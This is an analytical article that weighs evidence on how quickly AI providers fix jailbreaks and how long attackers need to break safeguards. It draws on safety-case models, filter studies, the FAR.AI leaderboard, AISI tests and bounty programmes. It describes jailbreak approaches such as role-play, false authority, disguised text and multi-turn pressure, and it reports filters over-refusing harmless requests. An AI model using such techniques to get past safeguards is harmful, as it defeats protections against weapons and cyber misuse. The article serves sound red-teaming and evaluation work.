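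The company first asks experts to write a set of harmful requests that represents what such a novice would need. A red team then tries to get answers from the safeguarded assistant. The company scores each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as an answer from the same assistant without safeguards). For each tester, it plots requests answered against time spent getting past the safeguards. To avoid underestimating the danger, it hires skilled people, pays them for success, and lets them take the requests in any order and use any resource a novice might have, including jailbreaks sold on black markets.

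Constant bans would interrupt the testers' search, so the company doesn't ban them. Instead, it tells them when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty to their score. A separate red team works out how long the penalty should be by trying to get past the identity checks. Experts then adjust the result to account for illegal methods that testers can't use.

The company combines the curves into a function E(r), the total time it takes to evade the safeguards for r requests. Suppose that a novice with an unprotected assistant would make Q requests a day. Reaching r requests would then take r/Q days without safeguards and r/Q + E(r) days with them. Clymer and colleagues assume that the novice makes the same requests in the same order either way, so the chance of success is the same but comes later:

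p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q).

For example, someone who makes 10 requests a day needs 20 days to make 200 requests. If evading the safeguards takes another 40 days, they need 60 days to get to the same point, and someone who would give up after a month doesn't reach it.

The last step needs estimates from experts: the number of attempts per year (a), the damage from a successful attempt (D), and the distribution of the time people are willing to spend, f(t). The expected yearly harm is then

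R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

The company calculates the harm with the safeguarded assistant and the harm without the assistant. It then compares the difference, which is the harm the assistant adds, with the threshold.

The company continues this calculation after releasing the assistant, because many more people will then be looking for jailbreaks. The red team keeps searching, and if the estimated risk is on course to exceed the threshold, the company has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. To test whether a month is short enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden universal jailbreak that makes the safeguards useless. With their example settings, the risk took three months to exceed the threshold, because novices needed time to use the assistant's help. Under those settings, a provider's safeguards could fail completely for a month and the risk would still be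 acceptable.

That striking result favors providers, but it comes from invented settings. The paper describes its model as a toy with highly uncertain parameters and the one-month limit as arbitrary. The simulation also assumes that a new jailbreak doesn't change how many people make an attempt. This seems doubtful, since news of a universal jailbreak could easily tempt people who otherwise wouldn't have tried.

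### Fixes every 24 hours

The hypothetical company also updates its assistant and output classifiers every 24 hours to fix new jailbreaks. It trains them on jailbreaks that the classifiers detect, that people report online, or that researchers submit for a reward, and on those it buys on black markets when the price drops to what a novice might pay.

Daily fixes are awkward to test because a tester who finds a universal jailbreak could use it on the whole set of requests before the next update. A real novice would probably gain less from this, because they need time to act on each answer. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the company apply a fix after 24 hours or after a tester has obtained a set number of answers, whichever comes first. In their example the number is three, because the experts judge that a novice can't benefit from more than three answers a day.

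If testers rarely find jailbreaks, the company sees too few fixes to judge how well they work, so it edits each jailbreak into several variants and gives each variant to a different tester. Each discovery then provides several trials, and the result depends less on luck.

The 24 hours are part of the design, and nobody measured them at a real provider. They also start when the provider learns of a jailbreak, while F starts at the jailbreak's first use. A jailbreak that no classifier detects and nobody reports could keep working for months even though the provider updates its models every day.

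The limit of three answers matters just as much. If an attacker can benefit from 100 answers in the first afternoon, a fix the next morning comes too late. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is hard to make for harms that take only a few requests, and they leave open how to handle harms that happen quickly. The safety case explains well what conditions would have to hold for fast fixes to keep risk low, but it can't show whether any current model meets those conditions.

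### Two million conversations

Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, looked for signs of the contest in real conversations. They gathered 2,224,629 conversations from six public collections, including general chats and red-teaming events at the hacker conference DEF CON, and analysed a sample of 103,981. If each fix forces users to write cleverer jailbreaks, their prompts should become more complex. The researchers measured complexity in a dozen ways, such as length, variety of vocabulary and how far software could compress the text. Jailbreaks were hardly more complex than ordinary conversations.

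Only one collection, WildChat, covered a long enough period to show a trend. Its users' messages stayed about equally complex and equally toxic over time, but the toxicity of the answers fell in June 2023 (Cliff's delta = −0.217). Ignoring ties, this means that a randomly chosen answer from after the change was less toxic than one from before it about 61% of the time. The difference is modest, but the authors treat only values below 0.15 in size as negligible. They concluded that defences are advancing while the limits of human ingenuity hold attackers back.

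This conclusion goes well beyond the data. Creo and colleagues counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if software rated both the user's messages and the answers as toxic. This method could count a conversation where a user swears at a chatbot and gets a crude joke back, yet miss one where a user politely asks for malware and receives it.

The fall in toxicity also happened in a single step. WildChat attributes it to updates of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and toxicity then stayed level until a small rise in the last month (0.125). Shen and colleagues, whose tests appear in the previous section, found that jailbreaks worked almost as often on the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 as on the March version. WildChat also includes GPT-4, so the findings don't strictly contradict each other, but the drop in toxicity may have had little to do with jailbreaks.

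Prompt complexity is also not a good measure of adaptation. Users don't need complicated prompts if simple ones keep working, and a user who replaces a blocked prompt with an equally simple one has still adapted.

Finally, WildChat came out in 2024, and its conversations involve models and safeguards that providers have since replaced. The study does support a narrower claim in the providers' favour, that most people who try to misuse a chatbot use simple prompts, so a provider that can stop those prompts may stop most of these people. Creo and colleagues call even this situation fragile, because researchers could publish more sophisticated attacks for laypeople to copy.

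### Known jailbreaks against content filters

Many published success rates for attacks come from tests of a model without the filters that a provider might put around it. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics, 2026) tested attacks with filters checking both the prompt and the answer. The researchers used ten published attack methods, six filters and seven models, five of them small open-weight models and two from OpenAI. They also collected 417 harmful requests and paired each with a harmless one on the same topic.

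The filters stopped most attacks. On GPT-4o, for instance, an attack that rewrites requests to hide their purpose got harmful answers 76% of the time without a filter. OpenAI's moderation tool missed 39% of these attempts at both stages, Meta's LlamaGuard missed 3%, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3, acting as a filter, missed 1%. An attack that presents the request as a programming task worked 71% of the time without a filter, and the same three filters missed 41%, 13% and 2%. Not every attempt that a filter misses produces a harmful answer, so the attacks' success rate against the whole system could be lower than these miss rates.

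To see what this protection costs honest users, Xin and colleagues ran the filters on the harmful and harmless requests without any jailbreak:

| Filter | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 77% | 5% |
| LlamaGuard | 96% | 6% |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% |
| o3 | 99% | 14% |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% |

PromptGuard caught almost every attack by flagging almost everything. This weakens the paper's main finding that at least one filter can detect nearly every attack, since any filter that blocks all requests would do so. The results for o3 are much better evidence, but o3 took about seven seconds and cost about one cent per conversation, which is a lot for a service that handles millions of them. It also flagged one in seven harmless requests.

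These rates would be far lower in ordinary use, because Xin and colleagues chose harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones, such as one for a history of bomb technology. Anthropic's 0.05% figure for its newer classifiers comes from real traffic, most of which has nothing to do with weapons. A historian or a nurse may see rates closer to those in the table.

The study has some errors too. In one case, it reports that LlamaGuard caught 92% of the attacks at the first stage but let 21% through both stages, which is impossible because at most 8% could have passed the first. The general pattern doesn't depend on that entry, but small differences between filters deserve little weight.

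The study's main weakness as evidence about speed is that attackers had no chance to adapt to the filters. Most of the attacks came from papers and were designed to beat a model's refusals, not these filters, and several are older than o3. Xin and colleagues' budget was also too small for large numbers of attempts. They showed that a provider can catch up with known attacks by adding a good filter, but they didn't measure how long users would then need to get past it.

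### Hidden traffic, new accounts and honest users

One objection to the provider's case is that providers can't review all of their traffic. A business that handles medical records or trade secrets may insist on a private deployment in which the provider keeps no logs. Classifiers can still block requests there as they arrive, but the provider can't search past conversations for a jailbreak that got through, or use it to train the next classifier. Greenblatt recognised that privacy might prevent his kind of monitoring on a general service. He thought companies should get customers used to having no privacy in what they ask powerful models. Many businesses would probably refuse those terms, including some of a provider's best customers.

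Accounts are replaceable as well. Suppose an attacker needs 200 answers and the provider bans each account after 20, so the attacker needs nine replacements. The bans delay the attacker by about a working day if each replacement takes an hour, or about two months if each takes a week. The identity checks therefore matter more than the ban. In June 2026, Anthropic couldn't tell which of its customers were foreign nationals, which suggests that these checks were limited even at a leading provider. A provider can recognise a returning banned user without knowing their nationality, but verifying passports would have let Anthropic identify both returning users and foreign nationals.

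Stricter filters also annoy honest users, some of whom may leave. Before the suspension, Anthropic said that many users had complained that Fable 5's safeguards were too broad. The classifier that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique then flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic passed blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so that users still got an answer.

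Complaints don't show that customers left, but the Fable 5 fix did not fully meet the condition set at the start, that false refusals stay about level. Anthropic promised to refine the classifier but did not say in its announcement how many more harmless requests the classifier was blocking in the meantime.

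## The case that the answer differs by harm, provider and model access

Testers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, needed about 5 hours to find a jailbreak for biological misuse on one language model, and about 10 minutes to find one for other harms on the same model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a late 2025 talk about his team's work at AISI, Xander Davies said the time ranged from about 30 minutes to 5 hours between providers. He said he had seen much less progress on models whose parameters attackers can change directly.

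Differences this large within one period suggest that the question has no single answer. A provider can be well ahead of users on biological weapons and far behind them on explosives. People who take this view usually add that investment determines who is ahead in each case. In a competition that AISI ran with Gray Swan, more capable models were only slightly harder to break, although Davies recalled that when he entered the field, some people expected smarter models to recognize jailbreaks by themselves. He instead credited classifiers and targeted training, which on one pair of models had raised the time his team needed to break them about 40-fold.

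His figures are rough, as he said, and they come from one team of specialists attacking models he didn't name. He also inferred the role of investment from where robustness improved, without comparing what providers spent. His team eventually broke every model it tested, so the models differed in how long a jailbreak took.

### FAR.AI's comparison of four models

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) compared providers under much more uniform conditions. The team, which works with the research nonprofit FAR.AI, finished testing the flagship models of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in July 2026.

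The attacks drew on a catalogue of 67 jailbreak techniques, most adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. The techniques include role-play, false claims of authority and disguised text, and can be combined in over 100 million ways. Software assembled 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer designed another 500. Every model was tested on the same 1,500 attacks.

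The researchers wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 for each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half asked for technical details without giving a purpose, and half made the harmful purpose plain. To save money, they first tried each jailbreak on 8 requests per domain. If it worked on at least half, they tried 24 others, and if it worked on half of those too, they ran all 72. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72. An answer counted only if software classified it as complying, addressing the request and containing at least half of the harmful details on a checklist, but nobody checked whether those details were correct.

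| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | From 500 expert attacks | Total | Average cost per jailbreak found by random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | none found |

On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal in at least one domain. Across the ten pairings of the two weaker models with the five domains, the expert tended to have higher success rates where random search had already done well (rank correlation 0.93). The weak points therefore seem to depend on the provider and the domain rather than on one lucky prompt.

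The average cost in the table is total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found. A real attacker needs only one, and ten near-copies of the same idea don't make it ten times easier to find. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated the cost for someone who tests combinations one at a time, screens each on 8 requests, confirms the promising ones on about 100, and stops at the first success. Roughly,

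cost = price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried before a success.

By this measure, a jailbreak costs $102 to $206 on Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain. These ranges exclude biology, where the researchers found no jailbreaks. Wherever they found none, they estimated with 95% confidence that finding one, if it exists, would cost more than $14,200. All these prices assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's software.

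The two measures differ on which harm is easiest. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), lists cyber as Grok 4.5's cheapest domain, at $24 per jailbreak found, but cyber is the most expensive of the four broken domains for an attacker who stops at one jailbreak. The models rank the same on both measures, and the ranking held when the researchers varied their assumptions. The study is therefore stronger evidence about differences between providers than about small differences between harms.

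### Why biology is different

Biology is the one large exception. The researchers found no universal biology jailbreak on any of the four flagship models. Between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, xAI improved its defenses against these attacks only in biology. The expert set had ten universal biology jailbreaks for the earlier model and none for the later one, while the counts in the other four domains stayed about the same or rose.

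How each service handled plain requests, with no jailbreak, indicates where its provider had added extra layers of protection. Google's service blocked 97% to 100% of biology requests before Gemini produced anything, but at most 3% in any other domain. Grok's blocked over 80% in biology and none in cyber or explosives. OpenAI's blocked most requests in biology and cyber but few elsewhere, and Anthropic's blocked all requests in every domain. Early blocking can't fully explain resistance to jailbreaks, because GPT-5.6 Sol also resisted the chemical jailbreaks, although almost none of the plain chemical requests to it were blocked this way.

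The zeros for biology may partly reflect scoring errors. People who checked a sample of 600 answers found that the scoring software had missed 33% of the successful biology jailbreaks, compared with 11% in cyber. If it missed a third of successes at random, even a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score only 67%, below the 75% threshold. Ten biology jailbreaks did pass on Grok 4.3, so the misses can't be that evenly spread, but some effective ones may have failed to qualify.

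Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, explained the difference partly by history. Providers' voluntary commitments concentrated on biology, and safeguards take about a year to get ready for use, according to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, The Cognitive Revolution's notes to a podcast interview with him. He also thinks harmful and harmless requests are easier to tell apart in biology. International conventions list the chemical weapons themselves, so the sensitive part is manufacturing, which overlaps heavily with ordinary industry. In cyber, writing a tool that hides an intruder is not very different from writing part of an operating system, and providers earn much of their money from coding.

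This complicates the claim that investment decides everything. The same spending may achieve less in cyber than in biology, or lead to more false refusals. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the cyber attacks, so investment evidently helps there. But FAR.AI sent the models only harmful requests, so its results don't show how many harmless ones they refuse. Gleave said that when he asked Fable 5 how sake is fermented, it treated this as a biology question and passed him to an older model.

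Providers also choose which gaps to close. Gleave said that when FAR.AI reported what it considered a severe universal jailbreak to one developer, the reply was, "Sorry, that's not on our roadmap." Another developer treated the same kind of result as an emergency. The time to fix (F) can therefore be long at one provider because nobody is trying to shorten it. In its launch post, FAR.AI argues that every weakness it found has a defence already in use elsewhere. That is plausible, but FAR.AI has not shown how long a weaker provider would take to install those defences, or how they would affect harmless requests.

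### Why public techniques set only a floor

FAR.AI used static attacks, which its testers fixed in advance, and left out methods that adjust the attack based on a model's responses. Those methods require more resources but can work especially well against strong safeguards. The testers also rebuilt most of the public techniques because they expected providers to have already blocked the exact prompts. A model that fails such a test has a serious problem, but passing shows only that it resisted attacks that didn't adapt to its responses.

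A model that scored zero could also still have many working jailbreaks. If 0.3% of 100 million possible combinations worked, there would be 300,000 jailbreaks, and 1,000 random draws would still miss all of them about 5% of the time. The expert's 500 failures make that many unlikely, since expert attacks succeeded far more often than random ones on the weaker models, but they can't rule out a smaller number. Gleave said that a determined expert can break the best-defended models, given weeks.

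Adapting an attack over a conversation can greatly change its success rate, and the effect differs by model. *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the technology company Cisco tested 15 closed models with single prompts and with attacks that develop over a conversation. From single prompts to conversations, the success rate rose from about 18% to 73% on Gemini 3 Pro, from a few percent to nearly 25% on GPT-5.4, and from a few percent to between 11% and 16% on Anthropic's models. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did fairly badly against single prompts but had the lowest rate in conversations, about 8%. These tests don't measure universal jailbreaks, but they show that a ranking based on one kind of attack may not hold for another.

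A model's vulnerability can also depend on its settings. The multi-turn attacks succeeded 88% of the time against Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode off, and about half as often with it on. According to iAfrica, Gray Swan's hazard tracker also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

FAR.AI plans to update its leaderboard as new models come out, and a provider's position could change quickly. In August 2026, the security company F5 added sixteen models to its own ranking of model security, with Grok 4.5 entering at the bottom and Fable 5 at the top (F5, 2026). A later edition of F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* has Grok 4.7 High in third place, ahead of Claude Opus 5. F5 uses different tests, so this doesn't show that Grok 4.7 would pass FAR.AI's, but the change is a good reason to treat the July results as a snapshot.

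### Where a refused user can go

If providers differ this much, a user whom one model refuses can try another. Suppose that someone can choose among several equally useful models, and that model i is open to jailbreaks for a share sᵢ of the time. If the open periods are independent, the share of time in which at least one model is open is

1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…(1 − sₖ).

If four models are each open 10% of the time, the chance that at least one is open is about 34%. If one of the four is always open, the chance is 100%, however good the others are. The same reasoning applies to Davies's range of times. Someone willing to use any provider needs about 30 minutes, even if the strongest provider raises its own time from 5 hours to 50.

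The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has a draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks. A jailbreak scores zero for capability gain if it gives an attacker nothing beyond what existing tools or less protected models already offer, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. A jailbreak could therefore lose its importance within a year or two without anybody fixing it, as other models catch up.

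Open-weight models are the extreme case, because the provider can't fix copies that people have already downloaded. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that the provider can't withdraw them either. In the simple model, F becomes infinite for those copies, so the first jailbreak keeps working on them permanently. FAR.AI tests every leading open-weight release and has never needed more than a few hours to jailbreak one, according to The Cognitive Revolution. Safeguards also barely slowed AISI's own tests.

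Gleave expects that if every US developer adopted the best existing safeguards, the remaining misuse would move to open-weight models, most of which come from China. Government rules may not reach misuse of these models. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the White House's voluntary reviews of cyber risk reportedly do not cover open models.

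Strict safeguards can drive honest users as well as attackers to open-weight models, so a provider that blocks more cyber requests may also lose defenders. In July 2026, OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself.

### How far open-weight models lag

Displacement matters less if the models without enforceable safeguards are much weaker. Recent estimates put them only a few months behind:

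| Estimate | What it measures | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI, a research organisation, based the May estimate on an index that combines many benchmarks. The average gap since January was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's October figure for cyber, listed in *Open-weight models*, is for GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model on a separate cyber index.

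On AISI's 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. AISI considers the simulation weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. In 2025 it measured a lag of 6 to 10 months, so by AISI's measurements open models are catching up. Epoch AI later estimated a longer lag, but this doesn't contradict AISI's finding because Epoch AI used different tests.

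Open models could still fall further behind closed ones. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in cyber ability in April 2026, with the closed models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and cautions that open models may not match those jumps on the same schedule.

### How long a safeguard can keep an ability scarce

If an open-weight model with the same ability appears L months after a closed one, the closed model's safeguards can keep the ability scarce for at most L months. Jailbreaks shorten that time. Let B be the time to first jailbreak and s the share of time the closed model is open afterwards. Within the window, users have access for

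s × (L − B).

If the lag is 180 days, the first jailbreak comes after 60 days, and users have a working jailbreak for 10% of the remaining time, they have access on 12 days and the safeguards block them on the other 168. Halving the share to 5% adds 6 days of protection, while shortening the lag by 30 days removes 27. These numbers are invented but fairly reasonable, and with them a month's change in the lag matters over four times as much as halving the share. Even a provider that adapts much faster than users could delay misuse by only about half a year.

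That delay may be valuable. AISI describes it as time for defenders to prepare by using the strongest closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have similar abilities without safeguards. But Gleave noted that some hospitals take more than a year to install security updates, which is longer than any lag in the table. Preparation is harder still in biology, because nobody can patch the human body as they would a program.

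The calculation assumes that the open model has the dangerous ability. A lag measured in cyber may not apply to biology, and AISI warns against assuming that it does. Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, as OpenAI did for its open-weight model gpt-oss. If that works well and other developers adopt it, L could be much longer for some harms than the general estimates imply.

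### How much the weakest model matters

Switching models takes some effort, and not every refused user will do it. According to FAR.AI's launch post, a refused attacker may find a weaker model, but may first settle for something less harmful or attract security staff's attention. The curious users described in earlier sections may stop trying. Gasmi and colleagues found that few of their alterations worked across model families, which suggests that switching can mean searching again for one that works. Still, running costs are unlikely to deter a serious attacker. One long AISI test cost about $85 on Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro, although V4-Pro made less progress. This argument depends most on how many refused users actually switch, which neither FAR.AI nor AISI measured.

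The strongest models matter most for the worst harms. If only one model can help with a particular attack, jailbreaking a weaker one is no substitute, and the outcome depends on that provider's safeguards until others catch up. But a strong model can also be poorly protected. In Epoch AI's data from May 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6 on general capability, against 158.2 for GPT-5.5 and 156.2 for Claude Opus 4.7, differences well within the margin of error. Two months later, FAR.AI found 249 universal jailbreaks on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Newer models have since moved ahead, and a general index can hide large differences in cyber or biology, but an attacker in May would have given up little general ability by choosing the easier target.

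An average over providers can still be useful for some questions. Suppose 80% of would-be misusers stay with a provider whose model is open 5% of the time, and 20% stay with one whose model is open 90% of the time. On average, they find their model open 22% of the time, which is the relevant figure for the volume of casual misuse. Someone willing to use either model finds one open about 90% of the time. That figure better describes a determined attacker planning serious harm, provided the model that is open more often is capable enough.

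## How long it takes to break a new model

If providers are pulling ahead of users, each new model should take longer to break than the last. The best-known evidence for this is in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, which draws on two years of tests of more than 30 AI systems. An expert needed 10 minutes to break one leading model and over 7 hours to break another released six months later, the 40-fold rise that Davies described in his talk.

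### Ten minutes against seven hours

In both tests, an expert red-teamer posed as an attacker seeking help with biological misuse. The tests measured how long the expert took to develop a universal jailbreak that made the model answer a high share of the harmful requests its developer had trained it to refuse. This standard is much stricter than that of Wei and colleagues, who counted any on-topic answer. AISI says that its universal jailbreaks draw out forbidden information almost as accurately as a similar model without safeguards would provide it. But AISI cautions that the success rates in this comparison don't show whether the answers were correct or whether a novice could have used them.

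AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. It links the longer time to companies' efforts to find and quickly fix universal jailbreaks, as well as to the classifiers and training that Davies credited. It expects a novice would need far longer than 7 hours.

Two models are too few to establish a trend. If the time needed to break a new model kept rising 42-fold every six months, as it did from 10 minutes to 7 hours, the next model would take about 290 hours and the one after that about 12,000, or six years of full-time work. AISI's tests in 2026 showed nothing like that growth.

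AISI doesn't name the two models, and different companies may have made them. If so, the comparison partly measures differences between companies, and Davies's range of 30 minutes to 5 hours suggests those differences can be large.

The two times also measure different kinds of work. The expert used an already public weakness to break the older model but had to invent a jailbreak for the newer one. The 10 minutes don't include the time spent discovering the public weakness, which may have been many hours. That time doesn't matter to an attacker, because a ready-made jailbreak is just as useful as a new one. But the comparison may mainly show that the newer model's provider had closed the publicly known gaps, which helps a lot against casual users but less against people who can invent their own jailbreaks.

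Luck could matter as well. Suppose that a tester has the same chance of success in every minute of searching, that each figure comes from a single search, and that the two models are really equally hard to break. The chance that the newer model takes at least r times as long as the older one is then

1 / (1 + r).

For r = 42 this is 1/43, or about 2.3%, so luck alone is unlikely to explain it. But under the same assumptions about the search, the 95% confidence interval for the true ratio runs from about 1.1 to 1,600. The newer model was probably harder to break, but "40-fold" is a very rough estimate of how much harder. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* claims only that the expert time needed is increasing "for certain models and categories of harmful requests", which seems about right.

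### AISI's tests of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), released with the GPT-5.6 models in July, describes several rounds of testing in which AISI reported jailbreaks, OpenAI changed the system, and AISI tried again. AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round, often within hours. Some let the model work through long tasks, such as finding a software flaw and developing a way to exploit it. The jailbreaks also seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact, although a prompt that gets past a safeguard can also make the model perform worse.

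Before launch, OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks that AISI had reported, but AISI still expected further testing to find similar ones. This account comes from OpenAI, whose own safeguards failed, so it probably doesn't exaggerate the failures. Its phrase "within hours" is imprecise and could mean 2 hours or 20.

The tests aren't comparable enough to show that safeguards stopped improving after 2025, even though the time was about 7 hours then and still a matter of hours in 2026. The earlier pair concerned biology, where providers have generally built their strongest defences, and the GPT-5.6 result concerns cyber. AISI's testers also had help that an outside attacker would lack. They could read the monitoring model's reasoning, had the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, and saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. An outsider usually learns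 only that the system blocked a request, and has to guess why. The same search would presumably take an outsider longer, though no published test shows by how much.

OpenAI notes, however, that its regular outside testers learn how its safeguards work and carry their techniques from one model to the next. If testers get faster with practice, safeguards have to improve just to keep the time needed to break a new model from falling. Four private organisations tested GPT-5.6 for more than a month from 3 June 2026, with access similar to AISI's. OpenAI says that before launch it fixed everything they found.

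OpenAI also ran automated searches for universal jailbreaks, using over 700,000 Nvidia A100 chip-hours. It tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks that take up to hundreds of steps. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. With the safeguards on, the jailbroken model solved 10.0%. After OpenAI added further protections, the success rate for this jailbreak fell to zero.

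That search would take one chip 80 years, or 1,000 chips about a month. People at AISI, who had extra access, repeatedly found universal jailbreaks in hours, so a large number of machine hours is weak evidence that a skilled person would need a long time.

OpenAI concentrates on universal jailbreaks because a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. It argues that if each exchange needed its own jailbreak, the attacker's effort would rise exponentially. That is true if one block ruins the whole attempt: someone who gets past the safeguards on 90% of exchanges has a 0.5% chance of getting through 50 in a row. If the attacker can retry a blocked exchange, the effort rises roughly in proportion to the number of exchanges. A narrow jailbreak found in an hour may then be useful to a patient attacker, unless the provider bans the account first.

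### Bounties and searches that find nothing

Bounty programmes pay outsiders for jailbreaks and could in principle supply many more measurements than AISI can. In May 2025, Anthropic (2025) offered invited researchers up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The programme tested an unreleased version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic trains these classifiers from a written list of what the model may and may not discuss. The programme closed on 18 May, and four days later Anthropic said participants would move to a new one for Claude Opus 4.

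The announcement gives the reward and the closing date, but we can't work out a time to first jailbreak without the hours people spent and the breaks they found. We can use the reward to estimate roughly how long people might be willing to search. At an assumed $100 an hour, $25,000 pays for 250 hours of work. An expert who expects to need 500 hours, or who thinks success is unlikely, has little financial reason to start. If nobody claims such a reward, the safeguard may be very strong, or the invited experts may have had better-paid work.

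Anthropic also runs a standing bounty programme through HackerOne, a company that manages bounties. *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* lists continuous assessment of Anthropic's safeguards among the programme's goals. A standing programme is better suited to measuring how long a model takes to break than a contest that lasts days, since reports could continue for as long as the model is in use.

Before Claude Fable 5 launched on 9 June 2026, an outside bounty programme ran for over 1,000 hours and found no universal jailbreak, according to the trade publication SecurityWeek. Anthropic made a broader claim, reported by Quartz (2026), that the US government, AISI and other outside organisations together spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5 and its sibling Mythos 5, and that none of them found one. In the month before launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of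 people working on cyber safeguards.

A search that ends without a break gives only a minimum. If testers stop after 1,000 hours, the time to first jailbreak could be 1,001 hours or 100,000. We can still estimate how easy the model could plausibly have been. With the same assumption of a constant chance of success, and an average of M hours needed to find a jailbreak, the chance of finding none in 1,000 hours is

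e^(−1000/M).

This falls below 5% when M is less than about 334 hours. So if every hour was equally productive, we can be fairly confident that the bounty hunters would have needed more than 330 hours on average. That is nearly 50 times as long as AISI's expert spent on the newer of its two models.

The hours were almost certainly not equally productive. If testers spent nine-tenths of them on ideas that others had already tried, only 100 hours were useful, and the minimum falls to about 33. A specialist team may also work much faster than the average bounty hunter. According to Expert Insights' *Anthropic Releases Frontier Mythos Model*, Anthropic acknowledged that AISI had made early progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. That fits the institute's record of eventually breaking everything it tests, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which calls breaking the model's cyber safeguards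 "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

Fable 5 was probably harder to break than most earlier models. The evidence is weaker than a measured time would be, because it comes largely from the provider and the most capable testers may have stopped partway through. If AISI had continued to a full break and published how many hours it took, that figure would have been more useful than the thousands of hours of testing that ended without a break.

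### Claims on launch day

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, after its own staff and outsiders had red-teamed it for about 5,000 hours. At least three security companies, NeuralTrust, Tenable and SPLX, claimed to have jailbroken it within a day, according to SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method*. All three benefit from the publicity of being early.

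The 5,000 hours may still have been useful despite these claims. NeuralTrust and Tenable got instructions for a Molotov cocktail, which is very different from reliable help across a whole biological weapons project. Red-teamers also have to look for more than jailbreaks on one topic. Still, the model's safety training was supposed to prevent such answers, and outsiders got them almost immediately. OpenAI's spokesperson replied to SC Media with a general statement about improving the company's safeguards.

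Something similar happened to Fable 5 the following June. 0DIN, a company that runs its own jailbreak bounty, says that eleven jailbreaks already in its catalogue worked on the model within hours of release. It calls eleven a minimum because Anthropic suspended the model before 0DIN had finished testing. The count is 0DIN's own, and the company sells protection against jailbreaks. But the timing is plausible, because a catalogue of old jailbreaks, like the public weakness in AISI's 10-minute test, lets someone break a new model without inventing anything. The first jailbreak then takes only as long as running through the list.

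The better-known claim came from someone who goes by Pliny the Liberator and is known for jailbreaking new models. Shortly after the launch, Pliny announced on X that Fable 5 was "liberated". SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Pliny published screenshots and the model's supposed hidden instructions, and claimed to have obtained useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation.

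Anthropic denied that this was a jailbreak of Fable 5's safety systems. Its spokesperson said a true jailbreak would have to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like bioweapons development or a sophisticated cyberattack. Anthropic said Pliny had only coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, a long-standing weakness of nearly all language models that leaves the separate classifiers working. It also said that some of the published answers didn't come from Fable 5, and that the others contained only general information that was already public. According to the company, a wider review of recent use had found no sign that anyone had got dangerous content past the safeguards.

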